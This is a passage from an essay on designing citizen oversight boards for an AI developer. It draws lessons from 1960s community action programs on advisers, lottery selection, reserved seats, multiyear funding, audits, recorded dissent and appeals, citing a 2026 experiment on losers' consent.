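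Arnstein thought partnership worked best when a citizens' group could pay its leaders and "hire (and fire)" its own technicians, lawyers and organizers. The power to fire matters because an adviser who works for the sponsor has a reason to call an inconvenient proposal impossible.

Berry, the director of the Community Action Program, sent agencies a memo, *Involvement of the poor in all OEO Programs* (1966), in which Shriver described an arrangement of this kind in Houston. Councils made up entirely of representatives of the poor oversaw the neighborhood law offices and could fire a lawyer for bad or unresponsive work. Shriver was promoting the program, and the memo doesn't report that any council had used this power. The better evidence comes from environmental programs. According to studies Gilman cites, giving communities technical advisers in those programs increased public confidence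 and led to better decisions.

Advisers to an AI board would need access to the model and its training, which a developer may resist for security or competitive reasons. Confidentiality agreements could partly address these concerns. But pay and advice would not have freed Philadelphia's councils from Mayor Tate's allies, who still decided which projects got money.

### Choosing members by lot

A lottery would have changed who sat on the Western Addition's organizing committee in 1965. Representatives of local organizations elected the committee, and all but one of its members were African American, in an area where about one resident in ten was Japanese American. If the neighborhood had drawn 30 members by lot and everyone had accepted, the committee would have had three Japanese American members on average and about a 4 percent chance of having none. Residents who belonged to no organization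 could also have been chosen.

In practice, most people decline. At the median acceptance rate of 4 percent in Spada and Peixoto's data, an organizer who wants 150 members must send about 3,750 invitations, and more if the panel has to match the population. Invitations are fairly cheap, but *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that a citizens' assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that in-person deliberation often involves only 100 to 200 people. Rahman reports that organizers went door to door for a 2024 pilot in Montrose, Colorado. This might persuade more people to take part, but it would add to the cost.

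A large AI developer could easily afford this. The more serious problem is that a lottery, while making a board harder for an organized group to capture, also leaves it with few allies if the sponsor turns against it. San Francisco's residents won their majority because their organizations could fill a church, boycott the program and threaten the mayor's next election, none of which thirty strangers drawn by lot could have done.

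A mixed board could keep some of both advantages, with most seats filled by lot and some reserved for organizations of affected people. Choosing the organizations would be difficult. Cohen and colleagues warn that many civil society groups in technology policy mainly pass on the opinions of credentialed experts, and that industry funds some of the others. Groups that want a seat should at least have to disclose who funds them and show that their members chose their representative.

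### Seats for existing authorities

Community action tested reserved seats more thoroughly than any other safeguard. For more than half a century, federal law has given public officials about a third of the seats on most agencies' boards. Shriver had wanted officials involved from the start. In the memo that Berry circulated, Shriver wrote that OEO would not let any one group, "even the poor themselves," run the programs. He dated it September 9, 1966, within days of the closing of CDGM's Mississippi centers, which poor people had very nearly run themselves.

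Seats for city officials might have helped most in Syracuse. They had none on Crusade for Opportunity's board and little reason to defend the agency when OEO ended its grant. With a third of the seats, they could have seen the accounts and raised objections early. They would also have shared the blame if the agency failed, which might have made them more interested in fixing it than in losing it. But the seats would not have affected the Syracuse training center, because its organizers worked through the university and not for a community action board.

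Officials also have to use their board seats. Newark's mayor stayed away from meetings for several years. An official who expects to lose most votes may prefer to attack a board from outside, where nobody can hold him responsible for its decisions.

The power officials get from their seats depends partly on the voting rule. Suppose a board has the legal maximum of 51 members, divided equally among officials, representatives of the poor and private groups. The representatives of the poor want to help public housing tenants organize, and all 17 officials object. If a simple majority is enough, the representatives need 26 votes, so they must win over 9 of the 17 private members. If the rules require two-thirds, they need 34 votes and must win over all 17, so the officials can block the plan with the support of just one private member.

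In return, the agencies seem to have gained some security. Local governments kept nearly all of them in 1968, and in 1981 Congress set aside most of the new block grant for organizations with this kind of board. But the reserved seats can't be the only reason, since many mayors were already satisfied with their agencies, and the agencies also provided jobs and services that members of Congress would not have wanted to lose.

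In most agencies the poor gained from being guaranteed a third of the board seats, but in places like Syracuse, where residents had controlled the whole board, they lost power by giving up a third of the seats. Officials on a board could also discourage its staff from proposing things the mayor would dislike, much as the threat of a takeover could.

The agencies' current mission statements fit the view that reserved seats made residents' role more durable but less powerful, at least where residents had power to lose. Kane (2025), in *From Democratic Engagement to Individual Self Sufficiency*, found that some missions still emphasize collective and participatory approaches, but that these are less common. However, a mission statement is a weak guide to what an agency does, and small budgets and state control since 1981 could also have moved agencies away from those approaches.

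This bargain would be harder for an AI board because the developer would be both the board's sponsor and the authority most able to end it. Developers already control the staff, the training and the information, so giving them seats on the board would add to their advantage.

Rahman describes a mixed board in Oakland, California, that oversaw the redevelopment of an army base from 2013. Its members came from labor, civic groups and the developers, and it heard complaints when the project fell short of its promises. Rahman thinks the board let the work go forward while giving residents somewhere to raise concerns. But the mayor appointed its members, as Tate appointed his allies in Philadelphia, and its job was to monitor promises that others had already negotiated.

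The best compromise is probably to give the developer and public officials together a minority of the seats and to decide by simple majority. They could then explain problems and argue against a proposal but not block it. Everyone should have the same term limits, which was not the case under the 1967 rules.

### Funding for several years

If OEO had committed money to CDGM for three years instead of six months, then to remove CDGM it would have had to stop paying an existing grant and explain why. A longer commitment would also have prevented the earlier gap in CDGM's funding.

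A multiyear grant could also have kept funding an agency that couldn't account for the money. The grant therefore needs a clause that lets the sponsor suspend payments for specific reasons, such as missing receipts, and requires it to resume them once the board fixes the problem. OEO could not have promised much more than this on its own, because it depended on Congress for money each year.

A program can also survive on annual funding, as the Community Services Block Grant has for more than twenty years. But the agencies it funds have supporters in nearly every county, and a new AI board would have few. A developer could make up for that by putting several years' money into an independent trust at the start.

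The board would also need to control how it spent the money. In his 1966 memo, Shriver worried that congressional earmarks would leave communities less to decide, even as spending grew. A developer could limit a board in the same way by funding it generously but only for surveys on a chatbot's tone, not for work on how the chatbot handles politics.

### Outside audit

In Harlem, an outside auditor might have established whether HARYOU-ACT's untraced $400,000 had been stolen or just badly recorded, and both Powell's critics and his supporters would have had more reason to believe the answer. In Mississippi, an auditor could have settled whether CDGM's discrepancy was $500,000 or $15,000. That would not have satisfied Senator Stennis, but it would have made his charges harder to use against CDGM.

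Community action had audits, but audits work as a safeguard only if the auditor is independent of both sides, and OEO had its own reasons to want a program cleared or condemned. In 1968, OEO took the useful step of requiring each agency's yearly evaluation to include a section prepared by the representatives of the poor, which went to OEO with the funding request. Residents could then tell OEO in writing that the agency had ignored them.

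To check whether the developer had trained the model on the board's text, an auditor would have to test the model's answers against that text and see the instructions given to graders, because an audit of the accounts would not show this. The board should choose the auditor, even if the developer pays.

### Recorded dissent and losers' consent

Under the 1968 rules, a neighborhood council could attach a written approval or dissent to its agency's plans before they went to Washington. In Philadelphia, Tate's allies could refuse to fund a council's project, but under this rule they couldn't have kept its objection from OEO. This safeguard costs almost nothing, but it gives the council no power to change the decision, so its value depends on whether anyone who reads the statement acts on it.

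Dissent may also affect how people feel about losing. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result as legitimate "losers' consent." To study it, Fulay and colleagues had 181 Americans, recruited online, vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers. The researchers made sure that everyone lost every vote.

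The experiment varied two parts of the process. Some participants first spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some, including part of the interviewed group, saw a chart of other participants arranged by how likely each was to support the proposal, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. Of the participants, 42 did both, 48 had only the interview, 44 saw only the chart, and 47 just voted and learned the result.

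The chart made the larger difference. Among people who had not given an interview, it raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though that estimate is less certain. The chart did not change people's opinions on the proposals. They seem to have found the decisions more acceptable because they could see who disagreed with them and why.

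Being interviewed made people feel more heard but had little effect on trust. It also weakened the effect of the chart:

effect of the chart on trust, for people who had given an interview = 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 standard deviations.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who put more into the process were more upset when they lost. If so, a developer that asks for people's detailed views and then overrules them should expect more resentment than one that asks for a quick vote.

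In follow-up interviews, participants said they wanted to see how others had voted, learn why a proposal had passed or failed, and be able to vote again. One objected that majority support alone was not a reason for a policy. A board could meet most of these requests by publishing its votes, the reasons on each side and a date for reconsidering the question. The Danish plan would go further by keeping minority versions in the text.

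To make the losing result believable, the researchers chose which profiles each person saw. Supporters of the higher minimum wage, for example, saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. The chart therefore increased trust in a result that no real vote had produced. A sponsor could use the same technique to make its own decisions look like the public's, which is a good reason to have an outside auditor check the count. The experiment's stakes were also low, since no policy depended on the votes. People may be less forgiving of a decision that loses them a job or an apartment.

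### An appeal against the sponsor

OEO's 1968 rules let groups petition if they felt shut out of a board or if an agency refused to fund programs the poor had proposed. A petition needed 50 to 100 signatures, and the board had to consider it at a public meeting and report its decision to OEO. But this meant the board judged complaints against itself, and groups could not use the procedure to challenge a decision by OEO.

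Shriver's memo describes a better safeguard on a small scale. Houston's legal program was to have a lawyer whose only job was to review complaints from people it had turned away. His decisions would be final, and nobody could penalize him for siding with a client. An AI board could have a similar reviewer for when the developer refuses to carry out one of the board's decisions. The developer would have to bind itself in advance, by contract or charter, to accept the reviewer's ruling.

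The best evidence that appeals work is the 1973 case in which a federal judge stopped Nixon's officials from closing OEO. The agencies had a clear law on their side and still had their grants when the judge ruled. CDGM's case shows why still having the grants matters, because OEO funded a replacement before CDGM's supporters could go to court. A right of appeal would have helped CDGM much more if OEO had been forbidden to fund anyone else until the appeal ended.

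The equivalent rule for an AI board would keep the board's text in force while a reviewer considers the developer's objection. That could be dangerous if the text contained a serious mistake, such as an instruction that helped people make weapons. The developer should therefore be able to suspend a provision in an emergency, as long as it tells the board at once and the suspension ends after a few weeks unless the reviewer extends it.
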